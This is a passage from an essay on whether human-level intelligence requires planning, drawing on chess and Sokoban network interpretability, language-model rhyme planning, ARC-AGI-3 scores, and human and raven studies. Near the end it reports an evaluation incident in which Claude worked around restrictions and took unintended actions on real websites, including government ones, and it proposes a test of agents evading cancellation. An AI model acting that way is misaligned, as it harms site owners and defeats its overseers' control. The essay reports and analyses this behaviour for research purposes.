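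*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) describes a theorem that did connect success with planning. It would have to show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes, it very likely contains a world model and a search process as separate parts. The search process would accept many different problems and return a solution to each, but it need not work by listing every option. Another researcher had offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof.

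Wentworth warns that showing that a system behaves as if it had these parts "gets no credit". He also rules out any solution that assumes the agent sees the whole state of the world. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, which came three years later, would meet neither requirement.

Wentworth's conclusion may not be true in the form he wants. A commenter on his post described an agent that starts with some plan and repeatedly generates a batch of possible world models. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan a little to suit each one, giving more weight to those that fit better. Over time its plan should approach the one it would have reached by first working out what the world is like and then planning, but it never stores an overall picture of what it believes. The agent still plans in a broad sense, because it predicts results and improves its plan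 accordingly. But it doesn't cleanly separate its model from its search, so an investigator who looked only for separate parts could miss the planning.

The same commenter gave an example in which planning is harder to find. A computer sends out robots that follow simple fixed rules. Each evening it keeps the rules of the robots that gathered the most of some resource, and the next day it sends out more robots like them. Neither the robots nor the computer plans, yet together they get steadily better at the task. The process is slow, so an engineer might speed it up by training the computer to predict how a set of rules will perform and having it search for rules that it predicts will do well. The computer would then be planning. The example suggests that pursuing efficiency, rather than success as such, leads to designs that plan.

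None of these theorems explains where an agent's goals come from. Richens and colleagues study an agent that acts on whatever goal it is given.

### Copying a planner's answers

A system between a lookup table and a planner could fit inside a computer. Engineers can have a planner solve many problems, then train a neural network to output the action the planner chose for each situation and goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes several uses of knowledge about the world. A system can plan with it when acting, practise with it in simulation beforehand, or act directly through a learned policy. When a network copies a planner, the planning happens during training, and the finished network may work more like a habit.

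A simple game shows how a network trained on a planner's moves can play well without planning. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. With 21 matches there are 223,317 ways the game could go, and a planner could search through them all. But the winning move is always to leave a multiple of four, if possible. If a network trained on a planner's moves for piles of up to 50 matches learns this rule, it will also play perfectly with 1,000 matches. The rule isn't a table of moves, since it covers piles of any size, and following it isn't planning, since that involves no predicting or comparing of outcomes.

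Like the noughts-and-crosses table, the network fails when the rules change. If players may take up to four matches, the winning move is to leave a multiple of five, but the network still leaves multiples of four and will lose to a good opponent.

A copied planner should therefore do well on new problems that share the pattern it learned from the old ones. It should do badly when something that was constant throughout training changes, such as the rules or what counts as success. It should also struggle when a problem needs much more calculation than those in training, because a network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of work on each pass whether a maze has ten junctions or ten thousand.

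Broader training makes such failures rarer. If the network had seen games with many different limits and received the limit as part of its input, it might have learned the general rule, which is to leave a number of matches divisible by the limit plus one. Engineers can add the changes they foresee to the training, but a human-level system also has to cope with unforeseen ones, and few human tasks have a shortcut as simple as the one for matches.

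A system that fails after a change may still be planning, however, because a planner with a poor world model fails too. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on recordings of experts at four standard tasks. In one task, the expert pushes a block into position, so the expert moves toward the block whenever it is far away. A model can predict these recordings well by assuming that the expert will approach the block, while making little use of the action it is given. When the goal changed to steering around the block, a planner that used the model did badly, even though each movement and position was familiar on its own. Changes of goal also harmed models that received the exact positions of objects instead of images. These systems searched through possible actions, but their predictions partly reflected the expert's habits.

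A network trained to copy a planner can also learn something closer to real planning. Suppose engineers train a network on millions of different mazes, far too many to memorise, and it then solves new ones. It must be calculating routes somehow. It might have learned shortcuts that work for most mazes, or its layers might follow several paths at once and keep the one that reaches the exit. The second method would be planning, even if the engineers had only trained the network to copy. A long or winding enough maze might defeat the shortcuts, but it could also require more steps than a planning network's layers can carry out. Researchers have to look inside the network, as well as count the mazes it solves, to find out which method it has learned.

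## Whether trained AI systems plan internally

When engineers write a search procedure into a program, nobody disputes that the program plans. A trained network is harder to classify because its developers choose only its general design and how to train it, and don't know in advance what method it will learn. Since 2024, researchers have examined several such networks to see whether they had learned to plan without being programmed to.

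### Two chess networks

Some of the earliest results came from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could copy a planner. They took ten million games that people played on Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict these 15 billion estimates. During a game, a short program collects the network's estimate for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate. The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people.

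Memorization can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The largest network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of which began from a position it had trained on. It was still weaker than its teacher, Stockfish, with a rating of 2299 to Stockfish's 2711 in a tournament between programs. The usual rating formula predicts that the weaker player will score about 9% of the points at that gap.

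Strictly by the definition, the whole system plans one move deep, since it predicts a result for each move and compares the results. But Ruoss and colleagues programmed the comparison themselves, and each prediction might be only a trained reaction to how the board looks. They also trained small networks in different ways. One that predicted the best move directly solved 66% of puzzles, and one that scored every move solved 83%. The researchers attribute most of this difference to the second network's much larger training set, so comparing the moves may add fairly little.

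The network was bad at finishing games it was winning. Its training data rated a move 100% whenever Stockfish had found a forced checkmate after it, so the network couldn't tell a win in three moves from a win in five. It also had no record of its earlier moves. It could therefore switch from one winning line to another, and it occasionally drew or lost. For games against people and other programs, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move once the network's top five moves all scored above 99%. The network's play was goal-directed for most of a game, but it lacked the steadiness that Soares thinks long tasks require.

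None of this shows what happens inside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally searches, with the search removed. The network alone picks a move in a single pass and still rates above 2600 on Lichess. It too had learned from a planner, since its training data came from searches by an earlier version.

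In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network merely recognised a promising sacrifice, its internal activity for h4 should matter little, because no piece goes there until White's next turn. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this one square at a time, using a method called activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, where its top move was different, and copied the activity for one square into its run on the original board.

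They did this for 22,500 puzzles that a weaker version of the network had failed to solve. Patching the square where the player's move after next would land (h4 in the example) cut the odds of the right move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the squares with no special role would have lowered it only to about 37%. They also trained a probe, a small model that extracts one piece of information from a network's activity, to identify the player's move after next. It was correct in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% when it used an untrained copy of the network.

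In these puzzles, the network represents a move it could make two turns later and uses it to choose the present one, so it does more than react to the current position. This prediction is half of planning, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. It may follow only the one line its trained reactions suggest. They also deliberately chose positions where look-ahead was likely. Look-ahead may not always decide the move, since *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors, which are roughly a network's trained initial responses, override it in a chess-playing network.

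### Plans in a puzzle game

Both chess networks learned by copying a planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned from reward alone. It played Sokoban, in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Unlike MuZero, the network had no separate component for predicting the results of actions. Bush and colleagues said the network would count as planning only if it formed plans, judged them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them.

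The researchers looked for plans by training probes on the activity for each square of the grid. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

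The arrows also changed in ways that looked like judgement. In one level they first traced a short route for a box, then switched to a longer one when the short route proved impossible. When the researchers made the player stand still for five turns at the start of a level, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately. During training, the network began to solve more levels with such a pause than without one at around the time its plans became readable.

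Bush and colleagues tested whether the network acted on these plans by building 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They then edited its activity to mark the squares on the short route as ones the player would never step on, and the first square of the long route as the next step. They didn't mark the rest of the long route, but the network took it in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size caused the same detour about 30% of the time. In another 200 levels, similar edits made the player push a box along a longer route in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

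This is the best evidence that a network can learn to plan internally without a planner to copy, and it supports the concern raised on Arbital that planning might appear where nobody designed it. Habit is a poor explanation for the result, because a network acting from habit wouldn't need to represent moves many turns ahead, and editing that representation shouldn't redirect a whole journey. The evidence that the network judges its plans is weakest, because it consists of examples rather than measurements. The network might repair blocked paths by simple local rules, without comparing the predicted results of two complete routes.

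The network's design may also have helped, since its memory has the same grid shape as the board and it does several rounds of calculation before each move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second kind of network and in a network playing a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they write that we still don't know whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. As for lasting goals, the first network had one aim, which training had built in. In some examples it coped with walls that appeared and disappeared, but nobody changed what counted as winning, so we don't know whether it could plan for anything else.

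### Rhymes chosen before the line

Chess and Sokoban are hard to play well without looking ahead, but it is less obvious that predicting the next token requires it. Researchers at Anthropic first guessed that the company's model, Claude, wrote verse word by word without much planning.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that a language model can plan ahead. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a line that ended in "rabbit". Features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began its own line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

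They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began with grey clouds and falling rain, and the model had originally continued it with a line about nature's symphony. With "green" injected, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green." In the rabbit poem, injecting a word worked only at the line break. These results rule out pure improvisation for these poems, because a word that the model had not yet written shaped the words before it.

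However, Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed the rest, or the model may sometimes improvise. Two candidate words were active at once, but no experiment showed that the model predicted how each line would turn out and preferred one. Perhaps "grab it" activates "rabbit" by learned association, and "rabbit" in turn activates "like a". The result shows that the model can choose a line's last word early and write toward it at a user's request.

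Later work on other models suggests that even this much planning is uncommon. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to write that word and to prepare for it. The researchers tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model needs to have "accountant" ready. The model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the coming noun made the models less likely to write "an".

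Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme that the models had stored at the end of the first line, and the larger models then used the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did, so the models had stored a rhyme without preparing for it. Even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several tokens ahead.

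Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three families, including some much larger ones. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of attempts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they kept drawing on the rhyming word in the first line. A plan can be readable from a model's activity without the model using it, and for most of these models improvisation remains the better explanation.

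Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after they have exhausted simpler ways of reducing their errors. Ordinary prediction training also does little to reward planning ahead. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an", and the model continues from the correct word. A model that trains on its own output must continue from its mistakes. If Hanna and Ameisen are right, the later stage of training, in which developers reward models for completing tasks, should produce more planning than prediction training does.

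### Reasoning in writing

A model that plans little in a single pass can still write down its reasoning and read it back. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied how much of the work models do before they start writing. One of their 12 tasks was to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a string. Models that had to answer without written reasoning did little better than guessing. When a model counted in writing, a probe could read the final answer only once the model had reached the last digit. One digit earlier, the probe's accuracy was still close to 50%. On easier tasks, the probe could often detect a rough hint of the answer from the start.

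Xu and colleagues conclude that language models look only a step or so ahead, but their experiment is better evidence about calculation than about planning. A person who decides to count the sevens in a long number has a plan, but she doesn't know whether the total will be odd until she has finished. The probe would have missed such a plan because it tested for the answer rather than the method.

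*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that when two language models generated random samples, their internal activity predicted the next few items, but accuracy fell sharply the further ahead an item was. The predictions improved as the preceding text grew longer. This is consistent with the idea that much of a model's plan is in the text it has already produced.

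If a model writes out three ways to fix a bug, predicts what each would break and picks the safest, then the model and its notes together are planning by the definition used here. But the writing may not reflect the process that produces the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Internally, it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. The model gave its explanation after answering, and reasoning written before an answer may be more faithful. A stronger test is to remove the writing, as Xu and colleagues did. Performance on the counting task then collapsed, so the model relied on the writing for at least that task.

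### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which nobody tells the player the goal. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), each game shows grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player may be able to press direction keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what completes a level. In one game, the player has to discover by trying things that small patterned tiles indicate which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

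*VISTA* (2026) explains that the scoring gives full credit for completing a level in as many actions as people need when they first play the game, and less credit for taking more. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels, which add new objects and rules, count for more. A player who presses keys at random until a level ends will therefore score badly.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, lists goal-setting among the abilities the test measures, and describes the player as choosing what to aim for from "its own intrinsic drive" and cues in the game. That description is too strong, because the games' designers decided what counts as winning and the player can see its progress from level to level. A player who works out that the tiles must match has discovered the designers' goal, much as a new employee works out what the boss wants by noticing what gets praised.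 Inferring a goal is harder than pursuing a stated one, and a human-level system must be able to do it, but it doesn't require the player to have a goal of its own.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% in the official setup. According to The Decoder, that setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that kept the reasoning from one step to the next and compressed older material. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official setup.

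Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one in September 2026. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long histories so that it can reuse earlier work.

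The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to treating the higher score as the model's own, since the software around the model made the difference. That is a fair complaint about a headline number, but the adapted setup preserves the model's own earlier work, so the gap between the two scores roughly measures how much the model relies on that work.

The gap may measure memory more than planning. A chess player who forgot all her thoughts after every move could still plan well, because she knows the rules and the board shows her everything else she needs. In these games, players have to discover the rules themselves, so a player who forgets them has to discover them again before she can plan.

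Two of ARC Prize's other findings are better evidence of planning. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which rules out blind trial and error. It also wrote compact sets of logical rules for unfamiliar games, in a shorthand it had made up, and could use these rules to predict the results of its moves. The main rival explanation is that models have practised on so many puzzles that they recognise a familiar type and respond from habit. Habit probably explains part of their performance, as it does for people, but it doesn't explain why a model would write out the rules of each new game.

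Some of the planning may also happen outside the network. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize to a small open model from the company Tufa Labs that plays the games by writing and running Python programs. If such a program tries thousands of sequences of moves and reports the best, it searches the same way the noughts-and-crosses program does. The network has to describe the game correctly and decide that a search is worth running.

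### Long tasks and obstacles

Soares's claim that finishing tasks and wanting things go together was about long tasks in the world. A game differs from these because it ends when the player completes the last level, and nothing in it tries to stop the player.

Language models have become better at longer tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that of the research tasks its agents were given that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. To finish such a task alone, an agent usually has to notice that something has failed and try another way, so this is good evidence of increasingly goal-directed behaviour. It is weaker evidence of internal planning, since an agent can write its plan down and some of the tasks may be routine.

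The results also varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. This gap suggests that skill at particular jobs matters at least as much as a general tendency to persist, which might have produced more even results. But the tasks may simply have differed in difficulty. We also can't tell from these results whether the agents have lasting goals, because a person supplied the task in every case.

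Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is more relevant to Soares's worry. During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

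This is the behaviour Soares predicted, at least on a small scale. Incompetence is an unlikely explanation, because working around a restriction usually takes more skill than stopping at it. However, Anthropic was investigating cases in which something had gone wrong. To know how persistent Claude generally is, we would also need to know how often it stops at a restriction.

The incidents also don't show that Claude had goals of its own. A trained habit of working on the latest request would explain the workarounds even if Claude had no aim that outlasted the task. That habit would still be dangerous, because a break-in harms a website's owner whether or not the agent has lasting goals.

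Christiano's objection to Soares suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could let an agent get halfway through a long task and past some obstacles, then have the user cancel the task or ask for the opposite result. If the agent changes course as readily as the noughts-and-crosses searcher does when somebody reverses the rule, its persistence came from the request. The agent has kept the old goal internally if it looks for a way around the cancellation, as Claude did with the websites.

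## How much of human ability depends on planning

People are the only clear case of human-level intelligence, so they are the obvious test of whether such intelligence requires planning. Researchers can't edit a person's plans and watch whether her behaviour changes, as Bush and colleagues did with a neural network that plays Sokoban, so they rely mostly on tasks in which planning and habit lead to different choices, and on studies of people whose injuries have damaged one ability and spared others.

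### Planning and habit in the same person

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a game, now known as the two-step task, in which a player who plans reacts differently to the same reward than one who acts out of habit. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round, the player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the one the player picks may pay a coin. The chance of a coin changes slowly for each of these four symbols, so the player has to keep learning.

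Suppose she chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds and wins a coin there. A habit that strengthens whatever came before a reward makes her more likely to choose A again. If she plans, she switches to B, because it usually leads to the blue screen, which now looks better. Say she had estimated that the best symbol on each screen pays half the time, and the win raises her estimate for the blue one to 60%. She should then expect A to pay 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 53% of the time, and B to pay 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 57%.

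The players used both planning and habit. They tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a coin, as habit predicts, but this tendency depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen, as planning predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 39% for planning and 61% for habit.

These percentages don't measure how much of human ability depends on planning, partly because planning earns players little extra money in this game. If the best blue symbol yields a coin 65% of the time and the best pink one 55%, choosing B rather than A raises the chance of a coin from 58% to 62%. Each coin was worth 20 pence, so the better choice earned the player, on average, less than a penny more.

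Researchers also disagree about how much of the apparent habit is real. The newest evidence suggests that people can't suppress it completely. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, told 504 people that an option's colour determined its chance of a reward and that its position on the screen didn't matter. Before starting, everyone had to answer every question correctly in a quiz on the rules. After a win, they were still about four percentage points more likely to pick the same side again, even when neither of the previous colours was on offer. In another experiment, three days of practice did not remove the tendency.

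Ben-Artzi and colleagues were responding to *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, in which Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave players fuller instructions and found mainly planned choices, with little or no simple habit. Hare and Feher da Silva explain in their summary of this work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, that a planner who has misunderstood the game can seem to be acting from habit. For example, a player who reaches the blue screen from A might wrongly conclude that A now leads there. If she wins a coin and chooses A again, she is planning with a bad world model. Ben-Artzi and colleagues reanalysed data from 50 of the players who had received the fuller instructions, and found that they too had learned to favour a rewarded position. So some habit remains even with clear instructions, but a bias of four percentage points is much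 smaller than a weight of 61%.

Some experiments find little or no evidence of planning. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, 21 people played a version of the game without knowing which feature of their first choice mattered. Their choices showed habit but no detectable planning, which is unsurprising because they had no good world model to plan with. A second result is harder to explain this way. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of planning in 20 healthy adults or in 49 people with brain injuries. Players in every group took longer over their second choice when the first had led somewhere unusual, which shows that they had learned where the choices usually led, even though they made little use of this knowledge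 when choosing.

Planning may also shape habits. Daw and colleagues found that a brain signal researchers associate with habit learning also reflected planning, and did so more strongly in people who planned more. They had expected the signal to ignore the structure of the game. They suggest that planning may train habits, so that people can later make the choices they would have planned without planning again. Engineers do something similar when they train a network to copy a planner's moves. If so, a habitual choice today may depend on planning the person did last month, and counting only the choices people plan at the time will understate how much they rely on planning.

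### How far ahead people look

The two-step task can't show how far ahead people plan, because it has only two steps. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game like noughts and crosses in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions. They fitted a program to each person's moves. The program judges positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap to fill, and searches the most promising continuations. It also leaves out features at random, to reflect the fact that people overlook them.

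The fitted programs searched four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. There is some evidence that people also search this way, rather than just choosing the moves that a search would choose. Ten people whose eyes were tracked by a camera as they played tended to look at the squares that the program's search covered.

In another experiment, 30 people played over five sessions, and the planning depth fitted to their play grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings rose by 90 points, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. Depth also grew with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app who played for fun.

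The figure of four to six moves is probably too high. Players report looking fewer moves ahead, and van Opheusden and colleagues say people plan the later moves only loosely. The program also often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When the researchers made it stop earlier, the estimated depth was lower, but it still increased with practice.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study by van Opheusden and colleagues in an old debate about whether experts mostly recognise patterns or mostly look ahead. The results suggest that the two work together. Better players were better at remembering the features that matter in the game, and van Opheusden and colleagues think this lets those players judge more positions in the same time and so search deeper. But searching deeper isn't always enough to play better. When players had 20 seconds per move instead of 5,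 they searched deeper but also overlooked more, and their results did not improve.

The argument that human-level intelligence requires planning is mainly about new tasks, but people seem to look least far ahead in those tasks. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented variations on noughts and crosses and had 302 people play some of them once each. In 37 of 41 games, a program that looks only one move ahead, and scores each move by how much it helps the player and hinders the opponent, predicted people's choices better than a program that looks about five moves ahead. The exceptions included noughts and crosses itself, which people already knew, and some games in which completing a line loses.

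Looking one move ahead still counts as planning, but a player could often choose the same moves by following a rule borrowed from similar games, such as "extend your longest line". Stronger evidence for planning comes from people who judged games without playing them. Collins and colleagues asked 238 people to read the rules of new games and judge how likely the first player was to win. Their answers closely matched those of a program that simulates about six complete games, with both sides looking one move ahead. People can apparently roughly estimate a distant result by quickly imagining a few ways of reaching it, without searching deeply.

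They also reduce the work by leaving things out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, had people steer a dot through mazes that each contained seven obstacles. They proposed that people plan with only some of the obstacles in mind, and that the best selection has the highest value of

usefulness of the resulting plan − number of obstacles considered

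Each step through the maze also takes away one point, so an obstacle is worth considering only if ignoring it would add more than one step. Afterwards, people were better at remembering the obstacles that this formula selects, including some that were far from the best route but blocked an alternative. Other people saw the same mazes without having to plan, or followed a trail of crumbs along a route someone else had planned. Their memories did not fully explain what the planners remembered, so planning itself must have affected what people noticed.

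This raises the problem of how people know what to leave out. Ho and colleagues found the best selection by solving each maze once for each of the 2⁷ = 128 combinations of obstacles, which is far more work than solving it once with every obstacle included. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people build the simplified picture as they go. They start imagining a route, look for anything in its way, and add an object only when it matters to that route.

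Human planning therefore seems to take less computation than the word "planning" suggests. A person can plan with a small world model made for the occasion, a few imagined futures and a short search. A machine that matched people would not need to search as extensively as the chess engine Stockfish does. Researchers who looked inside it for a long search through a detailed world model might find nothing and wrongly conclude that it doesn't plan.

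### Patients who passed the tests but failed at errands

The argument would fail if somebody had full human ability but could not plan. The nearest known cases are people with damage to the front of the brain. *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three people with head injuries in this area. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, but they had severe difficulty completing several fairly simple, open-ended tasks, such as errands, in 15 to 30 minutes. They typically spent too long on one task.

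An intelligence test requires little planning. The examiner sets each question and the person answers it, much as a question-answering AI would, without having to decide what to do next. Someone running errands has to decide for herself when to leave the bank for the chemist. The patients' high scores therefore suggest that intelligence tests miss part of full human ability, and that an AI could answer sets of questions brilliantly and still be unable to organise a morning's work.

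It is less clear that these patients could not plan. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind after a delay unless something around them reminded them of it. For example, a patient might sensibly plan to buy bread after posting a letter, but not think of the bread when she leaves the post office because nothing there reminds her of it. If this account is right, an alarm or a companion might restore much of what she has lost. Similarly, AI models did far better at unfamiliar games when the software around them preserved their earlier reasoning.

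The more recent study by Holton and colleagues measured planning more directly. Ten people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, played the game of four in a row. They played worse than eight people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy people. The fitted programs suggested that they looked less far ahead and overlooked more. Yet in a larger group that included these ten, patients with this damage and patients with damage elsewhere had similar scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of abstract patterns, and on tests of memory and attention. The injury does seem to have affected planning itself in these patients, making it shallower without abolishing it.

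Even one patient is enough to show that someone can score high on tests and still fail at errands, but three are too few to show how often this happens or which part of the damage causes it. Patients who score well may also have lost some ability. Someone whose IQ falls from 130 to 110 still does better than about three-quarters of people, and without a test from before the injury, nobody would know it had fallen.

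The patients learned to read, count and hold a conversation before they were injured, while they could still plan normally. They show that people can keep much of their intelligence after losing some of their ability to organise what they do. A larger sample of such patients would not show whether people can acquire that intelligence without planning. That would require evidence from someone who had never been able to plan.

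### Ravens that seemed to plan

Behaviour that looks like planning but may be something simpler gives better support to the other side. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, taught ravens to put a stone into an apparatus to get food, and to give a bottle cap to a person in exchange for food. The birds also learned that some other objects were useless. In the tests, a raven had to choose one of four objects 15 minutes before it could use any of them in one experiment, and 17 hours before in another. The ravens chose the useful object much more often than the 25% expected by chance. In a further experiment, they usually chose it even when they could have had a small piece of food immediately.

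Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a simulated raven with no ability to imagine the future would behave in much the same way. The simulated bird stores a value for each situation and for each action it can take there. After every event, it adjusts the stored value by a fifth of the difference from what came next:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what came next − old value)

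In the simulation, the food reward has a value of 6. The first time the bird gives a person the cap and receives this food, the value of meeting that person rises from 0 to 1.2. On later trials, some of this value passes back to the action that led to the meeting, picking up the cap. After 35 rewarded trials, the number Lind gives for the real ravens' cap training, picking up the cap is worth almost 6, ignoring the small amount the simulation subtracts for each action. The small piece of food is worth only 2, so the bird picks up the cap, without any expectation of what will happen in 15 minutes or 17 hours.

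When Lind removed the value of situations and left only the value of actions, the simulated ravens took the small piece of food. So the simplest kind of habit learning doesn't explain the results. With both kinds of value, the simulation reproduced most of the pattern, including that the ravens did better than apes had in an earlier study. Lind attributes that difference partly to the ravens having had more training.

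The simulation shows that habit could have produced the ravens' choices, and Lind concludes only that nobody can rule this out. He had to guess some details, such as how often the birds had handled the useless objects, and the simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a later review of research on birds, treats the dispute as open. It also argues that birds have abilities beyond association, since chicks with no experience of the problem can get round a barrier by first moving away from what they want. This is evidence that learned association doesn't explain everything birds do, but it doesn't show that the ravens planned.

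Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about "futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no inborn tendency. Lind's simulated ravens meet that definition, although they never predict or compare results. A further experiment could distinguish the two explanations by letting a raven watch somebody take the apparatus away for good. A raven that plans would then have no reason to choose the stone, but one guided by stored value would still choose it.

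People probably do many things the way Lind's simulated ravens do. A man who picks up his keys every morning needn't imagine being locked out that evening, and much of what looks like human foresight may be habit. But the simulated raven learns to value an object only after repeated rewards with it. A traveller who finds that a foreign launderette takes only coins can go and get change, even though she has never been rewarded for taking coins to a launderette. The case for planning is strongest when people succeed on the first attempt, which Lind's mechanism doesn't easily explain.

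### Techniques that people copy without understanding

People can also succeed on the first attempt by copying someone who already knows how. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. They grate and wash it, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids to stand before baking them. The cooks generally can't say what each step is for. Boiling the root would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but enough poison could remain to do serious harm over several years.

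In this case planning would make things worse. A cook who compared methods by predicting their results would choose boiling, because it is quicker and seems just as safe, and she would slowly poison her family. She would do better to copy her mother. So some of humanity's most useful abilities rest on knowledge that the people using it couldn't have worked out themselves and can't explain.

Somebody must have been the first to use each step, but they didn't necessarily plan it. If one accidental change in a thousand improves a recipe, and every cook makes one such change a year, a cook working alone would wait a thousand years, on average, for an improvement. A thousand cooks would find about one a year, and if people copied the healthiest families, it could spread without anyone understanding it. This would be slow with manioc, because the harm takes years to appear and a family may be ill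 for other reasons.

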